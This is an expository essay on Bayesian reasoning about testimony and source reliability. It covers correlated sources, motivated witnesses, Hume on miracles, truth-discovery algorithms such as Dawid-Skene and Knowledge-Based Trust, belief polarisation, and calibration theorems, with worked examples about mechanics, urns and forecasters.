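Alvin Goldman argued that followers who depend completely on another person's opinion add nothing to it by agreeing, but Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general. The mathematics supports a narrower principle, that agreement counts as evidence if it is more likely when the first source is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the second mechanic glances at the pump before signing, and so signs 80% of correct reports and 40% of incorrect ones. The signature then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the owner's credence from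 69% to 82%.

Sources that never communicate can still make the same mistake. For example, several mechanics might share a gauge that sticks for 5% of pumps, whether failing or sound, and makes them all report a failing bearing. Otherwise they err independently. Including when the gauge sticks, each mechanic reports 90% of failing bearings and 10% of sound ones as failing. Two independent reports at those rates would raise the credence that a bearing is failing from 20% to 95%, but two reports based on the shared gauge raise it only to 79%. If fifty mechanics all report a failing bearing, the credence should be only 21%, because even when a bearing is failing, fifty fallible people would hardly ever agree unless the gauge had stuck. Laplace similarly thought that unanimous judges were nearly certain to be right, provided that no common passion or prejudice affected them all.

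Even partial overlap between sources sharply reduces their combined value. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where n sources estimate a quantity with equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, they are together worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than two.

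Separate observations by one source also overlap as evidence if its reliability is uncertain, because a source that is less reliable than its record suggests is less reliable in every observation. By the formula of Huang and colleagues, one report from a source that has been right eight times and wrong once has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Two agreeing observations from that source have a combined ratio of 15, rather than the roughly 20 (4.5 × 4.5) they would have if they were independent.

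### Reliability that varies by subject

A source's overall accuracy can hide large differences between subjects. If a reference work is right on 98% of dates and 66% of medical questions, and three quarters of its entries are dates and the rest medical, its overall accuracy is 90%. A reader who started from even odds on a yes-or-no medical question and applied that overall figure would be 90% confident in the work's answer, when they should be 66% confident.

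Reliability can also depend on which answer the source gives. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, points out that someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight is not equally likely to mistake a log for a monster and a monster for a log. The reasoner therefore needs error rates for this kind of claim from this kind of source. Narrower categories fit the case better but contain fewer past reports from which to estimate those rates.

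### Sources with a motive to mislead

Laplace's urn example shows how much a witness's motive can affect the credence a report deserves. A witness who is right nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn containing a thousand numbers. If a false report is equally likely to name any of the 999 numbers not drawn, the announcement deserves a credence of 90%. But if the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one of every nine false reports, the credence falls to 7.5%. The witness is still right nine times in ten, but the bet has raised the chance of a false report of 79 from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 90.

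The repair company's incentives affect the weight of its reports in the same way. If it reports a failing bearing in every pump that has one and in 60% of pumps that don't, its report raises the owner's credence that the bearing is failing only from 20% to 29%. But if it reports, against its own interest, that the bearing is sound, the owner can be sure the report is true.

A source can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose half of good pump designs and a tenth of poor ones pass a certain test, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the manufacturer runs the test five times and publishes only a pass, 97% of good designs and 41% of poor ones will pass at least once, so the ratio falls to 2.4. A reader who allows for this selection can correct for some kinds of slant, but must know or guess how many results the manufacturer left out.

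Hostile sources are harder to weigh because they can adapt. A listener who always believes the opposite of what an enemy says gives the enemy a reason to tell the truth. If their interests are completely opposed, the enemy has reason to change any pattern the listener could exploit, until its reports carry no information. A deceiver may also report small matters honestly for years to earn trust for one large lie. Past accuracy is therefore a good guide only while the source's incentives stay much the same.

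### Why improbable claims need stronger sources

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Millican expresses this maxim in terms of probability. Suppose the event has prior probability m, and testimony of a certain kind is false with probability f, whatever it reports. A true report of the event then has probability m(1 − f), and a false one has probability (1 − m)f. The report is therefore more likely to be true than false only if m is greater than f.

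Millican imagines a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test for it that is right 99.9% of the time. Among a billion people, the test would give 999 true positives and 999,999 false ones. A positive result therefore raises the chance of having the condition only to 1 in 1,002.

Hume's contemporary Richard Price objected that people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning number of a lottery, however many tickets there were. Millican agrees that such cases refute the maxim as he has formulated it. In 1967 the BBC reported that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up stopped the leading horses. Even if the BBC got one race report in twenty wrong, it would almost never falsely report that particular result.

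Laplace's urns show the difference between the two kinds of case. When a witness who is right nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn out of a thousand, credence in 79 rises from 0.1% to 90%. But if the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces white, credence in white rises only to 0.9%. A mistaken witness could name any of 999 wrong numbers but only one wrong colour, so the likelihood ratios are 8,991 and 9. Millican therefore revises the maxim to say that, to make a miracle credible, a report must be of a kind that would be even less probable, if no miracle had happened, than the miracle itself.

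Several weak witnesses can in principle do the work of a strong one. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, gives a formula for n independent witnesses who each report the event with probability p if it happened and q if it did not:

credence = 1/(1 + ((1 − m)/m) × (q/p)ⁿ)

If p is greater than q and m is not zero, enough witnesses will raise the credence above one half, a point that Earman credits to Charles Babbage. With a prior of one in a hundred million and a ratio of 9 for each witness, nine witnesses raise it to 79%.

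Millican replies that the witnesses must be independent and the listener must know that they are. This reply is strong because if there is even one chance in a million that nine people would collude to report an event that never happened, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed a million, and the credence stays below 1%. Earman, who doubts religious miracles, maintains that Bayes' rule cannot rule them out in principle, since people who follow it may differ over the prior and the rates.

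Improbable stories can also count against the person who tells them. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses a man called Henry who tells many improbable stories about unrelated events. Each story is evidence for only one event, but they all add to the evidence that Henry is a liar. The paper argues that this reasoning does not apply to testimony about a single event, however improbable.

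### Why not just average?

Averaging opinions is simpler than multiplying likelihood ratios, but it gives different answers. Laplace considers two independent witnesses who agree on which of two numbers was drawn from an urn. One witness is right nine times in ten and the other seven. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or 95%, that they are right, while averaging their reliabilities gives 80%. An average can never be higher than the highest individual estimate, so averaging ignores the evidence that independent agreement provides.

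Averaging also ignores the sources' priors. Suppose two forecasters share a prior, look at separate evidence, and both arrive at 70%. Their average is 70% whatever the prior was. If the prior was 50%, the combined evidence supports 84%. If it was 20%, both forecasters found strong evidence for the claim, and the right figure is 96%. If it was 90%, both found evidence against it, and the right figure is 38%.

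But if the two forecasters saw the same evidence, 70% is right, and multiplying would count that evidence twice. Averaging is therefore a sensible precaution when nobody knows how far the sources overlap. It may waste information, but it keeps a reasoner from becoming nearly certain of a rumour just because fifty sources repeat it.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that can adjust between caution and full Bayesian updating. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and multiplies the total by a coefficient, which roughly allows for overlap in the evidence when set below 1. To get each ratio, a language model scores the observation from 0 to 10, once assuming the claim is true and once assuming it is false. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the ratio worked worse, because the answers were inflated and often had the wrong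 sign. A machine can therefore use the right formula and still fail because its estimates of the likelihood ratios are poor.

### Designs that represent trust explicitly

A credence of 50% may be based on a thousand coin tosses or on no evidence, and a few new observations should change it only if there was no evidence before. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines how the content of a language model's belief differs from the weight of evidence behind it. In some of its prompts, a source that has been right 95% or 55% of the time states a probability without giving the number of observations behind it. Two older designs for reasoning programs store the weight of evidence explicitly.

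The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic in the 1990s. It replaces a credence with an "opinion", which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1, together with a base rate that applies where evidence is lacking:

probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

With eight observations in favour and none against, the standard settings give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The reasoner also holds an opinion about each adviser. Under the basic discounting rule, it multiplies the adviser's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the adviser, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. If a pump's owner has a belief of 0.5 in a mechanic who is certain that the bearing is failing, the owner's opinion becomes 0.5 belief and 0.5 uncertainty. With a base rate of 20%, the owner's probability that the bearing is failing is 60%.

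This rule treats distrust the same as ignorance. Advice from a mechanic who is always wrong would leave the owner's estimate at the base rate of 20%, while Bayes' rule would move it to zero. This rule is safer than Bayes' rule against a hostile source that adapts, but it discards the information in a consistently wrong source's reports.

Pei Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) is a design for a general reasoner that always has too little knowledge and time. It stores two numbers for each belief, frequency and confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable. Confidence is n/(n + 1) for n pieces of evidence, so it measures the amount of evidence, not the chance of being right. Three favourable cases out of four give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.80, while thirty out of forty give the same frequency with a confidence of 0.98. Four more unfavourable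 cases lower the first frequency to 0.38, but the second only to 0.68.

NARS and subjective logic usually combine evidence by adding up cases. This works for estimating a rate, such as the share of a factory's pumps that fail, but not for combining the reports of independent witnesses to a single event. If a designer entered Laplace's two witnesses as nine and seven favourable cases out of ten, NARS would give a frequency of 0.80, the average of the two. Subjective logic has other operations, including a version of Bayes' theorem, but the designer has to know which one suits the question.

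The main advantage of both designs is speed. Each step involves only a few beliefs, so neither program needs the enormous table of probabilities that exact reasoning may require. But neither design guarantees coherence, so neither is protected against sure losses. Bayesian methods can also represent the weight of evidence by spreading probability over a range of possible reliabilities, as Huang and colleagues do, but this takes much more computation when there are many connected sources.

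NARS also guards against copied reports. It attaches to each belief a record of the inputs behind it, and does not pool two beliefs whose records overlap. This works only if the records are accurate. If two newspapers rely on the same unnamed official, NARS would record their stories as separate inputs and count the official twice. A Bayesian program that treated the stories as independent would make the same mistake.

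## How reliability can be inferred when the truth is not known

A pump's owner can learn a mechanic's error rates by opening the pumps and checking the bearings. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) explains that this outcome-based method works wherever the truth eventually becomes known, as with a pregnancy test. Much of what an AGI would read can't be checked this way. No later event will settle why Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so a machine can't count how often a historian is right about such things. The alternative is belief-based updating, in which a reasoner rates a source by how well its reports fit the reasoner's other beliefs, and also uses those reports to revise the beliefs.

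### What one report reveals about its source

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a simple model of this, which they developed further in a 2003 book. With probability ρ, a source is fully reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it answers at random, affirming a claim with probability a whether or not the claim is true. If the claim has a prior of h, a reliable source will affirm it with probability h and a random one with probability a. Bayes' rule then gives two results for an affirmative report:

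new probability that the source is reliable = ρh/(ρh + (1 − ρ)a)

new credence in the claim = h(ρ + (1 − ρ)a)/(ρh + (1 − ρ)a)

Suppose that ρ and a are both 0.5.

| Prior of the claim | Trust in the source after the report | Credence in the claim after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

An unlikely report can lower trust in its source while still raising credence in the claim. Trust rises only if h is greater than a, meaning that the report was more likely to come from a reliable source than from a random one, so a low prior need not lower trust. As *Low prior probability and witness reliability* points out, it would be absurd if reporting the result of a fair lottery made a witness less credible. With a thousand tickets, a random source would name any given number one time in a thousand, which is also the prior probability that the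 number won. Trust therefore stays at 0.5, while credence in the reported number rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

Agreement from other sources can restore lost trust in a source. When one source affirms the claim, whose prior probability is 0.1, trust in that source falls to 0.17. If a second, independent source affirms the same claim, trust in each source is 0.33 and the claim's probability rises to 0.50. With four such sources, trust in each is 0.60 and the claim's probability is 0.90. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, start from the everyday version of this idea, that a story's coherence is at least some reason to believe it.

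The model is less convincing when one source repeats itself. A second affirmation from the same source raises trust from 0.17 to 0.29, because a random source would have contradicted itself half the time, but a stuck gauge never contradicts itself either. The model also penalizes inconsistency too heavily. If a historian corrects a date in a second edition, the two answers differ, so the probability that the historian is fully reliable drops to zero and both answers become worthless. Most real sources are neither perfect nor random, and rating them requires more than one question.

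### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patients' medical records, even when nobody knows the patients' true conditions. In a simplified example of the method, three sources answer five yes-or-no questions, and each source has a single accuracy.

1. Take a vote. The share of sources answering "yes" serves as the first estimate of the probability that "yes" is right.
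2. Rate each source by the average probability of the answers it gave. In the table below, A's answers have probabilities of 100%, 67%, 100%, 67% and 67%, so A's accuracy is 80%. B gets 73% and C gets 67%.
3. Recalculate the answers with Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. An accuracy of 80% gives A's answers a likelihood ratio of 4, while B's get 2.75 and C's get 2. On question 2, A and B say yes and C says no, so the odds are 4 × 2.75 ÷ 2, or 5.5, and the probability of "yes" is 85%.
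4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

| Question | A | B | C | "Yes" by vote | After round 1 | After round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 33% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 67% | 74% | 74% | 100% |

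Questions 2 and 5 both began with a vote of two to one. After two rounds, the algorithm gives its answer to question 2 a much higher probability, because A was backed by B on that question and by C on question 5, and B is rated more reliable than C. The algorithm ends by rating A at 100%, B at 80% and C at 60%, and it gives each of its answers a probability of 100%, but five questions are too few to justify that confidence. The ratings would be much more informative with hundreds of questions.

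Dawid and Skene's full method also estimates how common each answer is, and uses separate error rates for each observer and each true answer. It can therefore represent a doctor who often misses a disease but rarely diagnoses it in patients who don't have it. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a program that combines online workers' answers, alternates between the same two steps of estimating the answers and estimating the workers' errors.

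It may seem that this gets information about accuracy out of nothing, but the information comes from the pattern of agreement. Two independent sources with accuracies p and q agree if both are right or both are wrong, so that

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose that over a long run A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. These rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, where p is A's accuracy, so A is right 90% of the time. The other equations then give accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C.

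But 0.64 also has a negative square root, which gives A an accuracy of 10%, B 20% and C 30%. Sources with these accuracies would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether the three sources are usually right or usually wrong. The algorithm reaches the solution in which they are usually right only because it begins with a vote, which assumes that most sources are right more often than not.

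### Rating the web

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google applied this approach to a large part of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They wanted to rate pages by whether their facts were correct. The usual measures, such as Google's PageRank, rely on links between pages and so mostly reflect popularity.

Sixteen programs had collected 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". By default, the method starts by assuming that every source is 80% accurate. It works out which values are probably true, uses them to update each source's accuracy, and repeats both steps. Each source adds to the score of the value it states, with the same logarithmic weight as a source of known reliability. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If every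 page is only 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, "USA" has a 99.5% probability of being correct.

In practice, the programs that read the pages made far more mistakes than the pages did, and a machine that attributed its own misreadings to its sources would rate good sources as unreliable. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs and of the pages separately. In the same example, five programs read eight pages, and if each reading counts as a witness, there are twelve for the USA and twelve for Kenya. Three of the programs tended to agree with one another, so the method could treat the other two programs' six readings of "Kenya" as probable misreadings.

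The researchers rated 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. In a random sample of 2,000 sites, the ratings had almost no relation to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with trust scores above 90%, and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method had found many accurate sites that few others linked to.

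Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, might repeatedly state that the films are in Hindi. That earns it a high score without showing that it can be trusted on anything difficult, and a dishonest publisher could add easy truths to a site to raise its score. About three quarters of pages supplied fewer than five statements, so the researchers had to pool small pages from the same site, which gives a careful page and a careless one the same rating.

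### When the sources agree for the wrong reason

Dong and colleagues did not solve the problem of detecting copying among billions of pages. Shared errors exaggerate the evidence for a claim, as in the example of the fifty mechanics with one faulty gauge. When the reasoner must also infer how reliable its sources are, shared errors distort those ratings too.

Suppose that A and B belong to one owner and always print the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. C is independent and right 90% of the time. C agrees with the other two on 58% of questions, because all three are right or all three are wrong. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which treats A and B as independent, ends up rating them 100% accurate and C 58% accurate. It therefore ranks the best source last, and its confidence grows with every further question. A government that controls several newspapers can produce the same pattern.

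A popular misconception can make accurate sources look unreliable, even when no source has copied another. This happens when most sources have separately picked up the same wrong answers on a subject, and adding more sources of the same kind doesn't help.

### The loop between trust and belief

A reasoner that already holds an opinion can go wrong with only one source. The philosopher Erik Olsson devised a widely used model of this, in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. The reasoner's trust, t, is the average of the possible reliabilities, weighted by how probable each one is. A report that a claim is true changes the credence in it as follows:

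new odds = old odds × t/(1 − t)

The reasoner then trusts the source more if it already leaned towards what the source reported, and less if it leaned the other way. If its trust falls below one half, the reasoner starts to treat the source's reports as evidence for the opposite.

Suppose two reasoners hear the same source affirm a claim three times, each time from a fresh observation. The believer starts out 90% confident in the claim, and the doubter 10%. Both start with 67% trust in the source. They consider each level of reliability likely in proportion to its size, so 80% is twice as likely as 40%.

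| Reports heard | Believer's credence | Doubter's credence | Doubter's trust | Doubter's credence, calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1 | 95% | 18% | 55% | 18% |
| 2 | 98% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| 3 | 99% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The first two reports raise the doubter's credence in the claim. By then the doubter's trust is below one half, so a third, identical report lowers that credence. Every further affirmation makes the doubter more certain that the claim is false.

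The last column shows that this reversal comes from a shortcut. After each report, Olsson's reasoners store a credence and a separate estimate of trust. But a report links the two, because if the claim is true then the source is probably good. An exact reasoner would track every combination of the two. For this source, n affirmations would then have a combined likelihood ratio of n + 1, and the doubter's credence would keep rising. Von Sydow and colleagues therefore call Olsson's reasoners "naive" Bayesians. The shortcut is still tempting because the exact method has to reinterpret every old report each time a new one arrives, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many sources and claims.

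Simulations suggest that reasoners gain little by adjusting their trust in a source according to how well its reports fit their beliefs. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared ways of judging the quality of evidence. In one test, von Sydow and colleagues report, isolated reasoners received ten reports each. Those who kept adjusting their trust did about as well as those who never changed it, and slightly worse when the source was good. They also failed to notice sources that were usually wrong. A reasoner who mildly trusts a consistent liar at first comes to believe the lies, so the liar's later reports fit the reasoner's beliefs. Adjusting trust worked somewhat better when the reasoners began with accurate background knowledge.

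In the 2019 simulations, 50 reasoners each received their own evidence about a true claim, and some of them also exchanged opinions. The evidence was right 66% of the time. Those who communicated and adjusted their trust got closer to the truth at first. Those who communicated but kept their trust fixed later overtook them, because some of the groups that adjusted their trust had split into stable opposing camps. A reasoner who talked to nobody and kept its trust fixed would learn slowly but eventually reach the truth.

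### Polarisation from the same evidence

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) prove in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that such splits can persist even when the reasoners are faultless. Their best example reinterprets a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original views.

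Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters, and 80% likely that most experts think it doesn't. Bob thinks it only 20% likely that it deters, and 80% likely that most experts think it does. Both assume that a study supports the truth 90% of the time if the experts' consensus is right. If the consensus is wrong, they assume a study is equally likely to come out either way, because the researchers' bias then works against the truth. Two studies will therefore conflict 18% of the time if the consensus is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. So when Alice and Bob see two conflicting studies, both conclude that the experts are probably wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence and Bob thinks they probably accept it, her credence in deterrence rises to 88% and his falls to 12%, even though both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

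Beliefs can diverge like this only if something besides the claim affects the evidence, such as the experts' bias here. If the evidence depends on the claim alone, two people who agree about how it does so must move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues generated random probabilities for three arrangements that allow divergence, and it occurred in between 5% and 12% of the trials. They say that the results of the 1979 experiment can't prove the people in it were reasoning badly, but they don't claim that those people were reasoning well.

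People who differ in how much they trust a source can move further apart after hearing the same report from it. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) describes John, who starts with a credence of 25% in a claim and a trust of 46% in the source, and Mary, who starts with 75% and 54%. One report that the claim is true moves John to 22% and Mary to 78%, and after twenty rounds John is almost certain that the claim is false and Mary that it is true. This can happen without either of them changing how much they trust the source, as long as John believes that it tends to be wrong. *Polarization and disagreement* describes a result by Henderson and Gebharter that differences in trust can separate even people who start with the same credence in the claim.

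How often this would happen among rational machines depends on where their trust comes from. In Olsson's *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), groups split when people trusted others who reported falsely or distrusted others who told the truth. When people trusted each other and told the truth, nearly everyone came to believe it. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel later simulated 285 kinds of group in Olsson's model, and all of them polarised to some degree. They concluded that the simulated people were not fully rational, because those people never took disagreement as a sign that their own inquiries might be at fault. Olsson replies that groups polarise even when nobody makes any inquiries, so this failure can't be the root cause. His reply answers their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a careful reasoner should start out suspecting that a source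 is worse than chance.

Honesty alone doesn't prevent factions either. *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, a forum post that reproduces another simulation, found that factions formed when reasoners disbelieved those whose views differed too much from their own, even though everyone reported honestly.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* points out a limit to all these explanations. A Bayesian's credence must equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. Before Alice reads the two studies, she should see a 40% chance that they will conflict and take her to 88%, a 30% chance that both will support deterrence and take her to 96%, and a 30% chance that both will oppose it and take her to 54%. These average to her current 80%. She may end up further from Bob, but she can't expect in advance to grow more convinced. Yet people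 often can predict which way their friends or their newspaper will pull them. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that this can be rational too, but only if we give up some of the standard Bayesian assumptions. If a machine kept those assumptions and could foresee that its usual sources would make it more partisan, it would have to correct for the effect at once.

### Anchoring the ratings in claims that can be checked

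A reasoner can test its sources on questions whose answers it can find out for itself. Bovens and Hartmann's strategies for unreliable instruments include a form of this, calibrating the instrument against a more reliable one. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large database of facts, to set their initial ratings, which cut the average squared error of their probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key used to measure that error, so the real improvement may have been smaller.

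Verifying some answers can reduce the error caused by the two newspapers with one owner. Suppose a reasoner can check twenty of the questions, and finds that A and B each got twelve right and C got eighteen. It now rates A and B at 60% and C at 90%. When C disagrees with the other two, the odds in favour of C's answer are 9 to 2.25, a probability of 80%. This is below the correct figure of 86% because the reasoner still counts the owner's opinion twice, but it now favours the more accurate source.

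This remedy is limited because the claims a machine can check may differ from those it needs help with. A newspaper can get every football score and election result right and still be wrong about why a government fell. The machine has to assume that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to the other, and it can't test that assumption directly with the questions it can check. A source's record on checkable claims may therefore be only weak evidence of its reliability on motives, morals and the long-run effects of policy.

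### Judging sources by beliefs that came from sources

Checking is also circular in a more general way, because a machine that learned from text got most of its beliefs from the sources it is supposed to rate. If it learned medicine from a textbook and then rates the textbook by what it knows of medicine, the book will get a perfect rating whether it is right or wrong, so the rating is no evidence that the book is reliable. Von Sydow and colleagues find a version of this problem even in outcome-based ratings, which treat the final outcome as certain. For example, nobody observes a pregnancy directly. People infer it from a growing belly or, later, a baby, and that inference depends on other knowledge. One can then ask how the reasoner knows those other things, and the questions can continue without end.

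A machine can use its own beliefs to estimate a source's accuracy even if some of those beliefs are wrong. Suppose its beliefs on a set of yes-or-no questions are right 90% of the time, and a new source agrees with them on 74% of the questions. If the machine's errors and the source's are independent, a source with accuracy r would agree on a fraction 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) of the questions. Setting this equal to 0.74 gives r = 80%.

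The calculation depends on the machine knowing how often its own answers are wrong, and on the source not making the same mistakes. Suppose the source is right 80% of the time but repeats every one of the machine's mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same books. Then they agree on 90% of the questions, and the same formula gives the source an accuracy of 100%. To find the shared mistakes, the machine needs independent evidence, such as its own measurement, a prediction that fails, or a source that didn't learn from those books. It can get such evidence fairly easily about pumps and planets. Evidence about Caesar's motives is harder to get, because nearly every later account goes back to the same few ancient writers.

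## Why coherent reasoning does not guarantee calibration

A machine can have consistent beliefs and still overrate a source forever. Suppose it is certain that a source of yes-or-no answers is right 95% of the time, but the source is right only 70% of the time. If the machine starts from even odds on each question, it gives every answer a 95% probability of being true, and about 70% of them are. After 100 answers it has seen about 30 errors where it expected five. Under its own beliefs, the odds against so many errors were about a quadrillion to one, but it must attribute them to bad luck because it gave every other explanation a probability of zero. Its beliefs remain coherent, so it is safe from Dutch books, but anyone who knows the source better can still expect to win money by betting against it.

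A small doubt would have prevented this. If the machine had assigned a 1% probability to the source being right 70% of the time, six errors in twenty answers would have raised that probability to 87%.

Spreading credence over several hypotheses doesn't help if none of them is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin and a reasoner who considers only a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. If the supposed bias is 70%, each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so a lead of five heads makes the reasoner 99% sure that the coin favours heads. But over enough fair tosses, heads and tails will each repeatedly take arbitrarily large leads, so the reasoner will keep switching between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other. Most of the time, it will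 put the chance of heads on the next toss near 70% or near 30%.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved a theorem that seems to rule out the natural remedy for miscalibration, which is to check the record and correct the confidence. His forecaster knows the weather on every earlier day and each evening gives a probability of rain for the next day. Days can be selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the evening before, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after a wet day". If the rule selects infinitely many days, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the share of wet days among them will approach their average forecast.

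The proof defines each day's error as the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Since the forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome, the expected error is zero each day, whatever happened before. The forecaster therefore doesn't expect errors to build up in one direction, and the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). Over 10,000 days, the forecaster expects the average forecast to differ from the fraction of rainy days by typically half a percentage point or less.

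All these expectations come from the same beliefs that produce the forecasts, so the machine that treats its source as 95% reliable is certain that its record will settle at 95% correct.

Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%. The forecaster cannot coherently lower the next 30% forecast to 20%, even though that seems sensible, because the 30% already took the whole record into account. The correction would give one event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid concludes that a coherent forecaster must dismiss any evidence of miscalibration, however strong.

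He took this as a reason to doubt the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and he was reluctant to accept a theory that gives this a probability of zero. He recommended treating one's own probabilities like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which doctors use while it works and modify or discard when it performs poorly. He admitted that such a revision is incoherent and is not guaranteed to do better.

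In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane objected that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has worked out in advance how to respond to every future observation and discovery. No human or AGI could do that. When a real machine's forecasts turn out to be poorly calibrated, it may have met a possibility it had never considered. Adding that possibility is closer to learning than to contradicting itself.

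The theorem also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that a forecaster that never learns the outcomes and regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if it also regards them as independent. Suppose a machine assigns a 70% probability to each of fifty claims about Rome, relying only on one ancient writer whose claims it thinks are either all true or all false. It then knows in advance that the share of true claims will be either 100% or 0%, rather than 70%.

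### Sequences that defeat any forecaster

Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated whatever happened, but left the possibility open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out. For any prior, he describes a world where the real chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives a simpler example, in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

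For example, that adversary could face a forecaster who thinks every day has the same unknown chance of snow and at first considers all values of that chance equally likely. After r snowy days out of n, Bayes' rule gives this forecaster a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that it will snow the next day.

| Day | Forecast of snow | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | no snow |
| 2 | 1/3 | snow |
| 3 | 1/2 | no snow |
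| 4 | 2/5 | snow |
| 5 | 1/2 | no snow |
| 6 | 3/7 | snow |

It snows every second day, and the forecasts approach 50%, the correct overall share of snowy days. An auditor who grouped all forecasts from 40% to 60% would soon find nothing wrong. Yet it never snows when the forecast is exactly 50%, and it always snows when the forecast is a little lower. The forecaster can't learn this, because its prior treats the order of the days as irrelevant. A forecaster whose prior allowed for alternating weather would learn the pattern, but the adversary would then produce a different one.

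Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. If police concentrate patrols on the streets where a machine predicts burglaries, burglars may move to streets where it predicted none.

Belot uses a game to go further than Oakes. Two players take turns adding as many days of weather as they like to a sequence. The first player wants an endless sequence on which the forecaster is calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it. The second player can always win by adding contrary weather on every turn until the forecaster's average error reaches 25 points, either on the days with forecasts below 50% or on the rest. When the second player can always keep the result out of a set of sequences, mathematicians call that set "meagre" and regard it as negligibly small. In this sense, every forecaster is calibrated only on a negligible set of sequences, even though a coherent forecaster is certain of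 being calibrated.

### Whether the certainty is a defect

Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) argues that coherence makes an agent arrogant about its own ability to learn ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He imagines an agent that sees an endless series of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the series will eventually repeat itself for ever. No finite run of digits permanently settles the question for an open-minded agent. An adversary can therefore show it a repeating pattern until its credence in repetition passes 50%, break the pattern until the credence falls below 50%, and continue this cycle endlessly. Sequences that frustrate the agent in this way are typical in the topological sense, but coherence requires the agent to give them a total probability of zero. Belot thinks that a reasonable person could admit some chance of meeting such a sequence, and he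 counts it against the Bayesian account of rationality that it forbids this.

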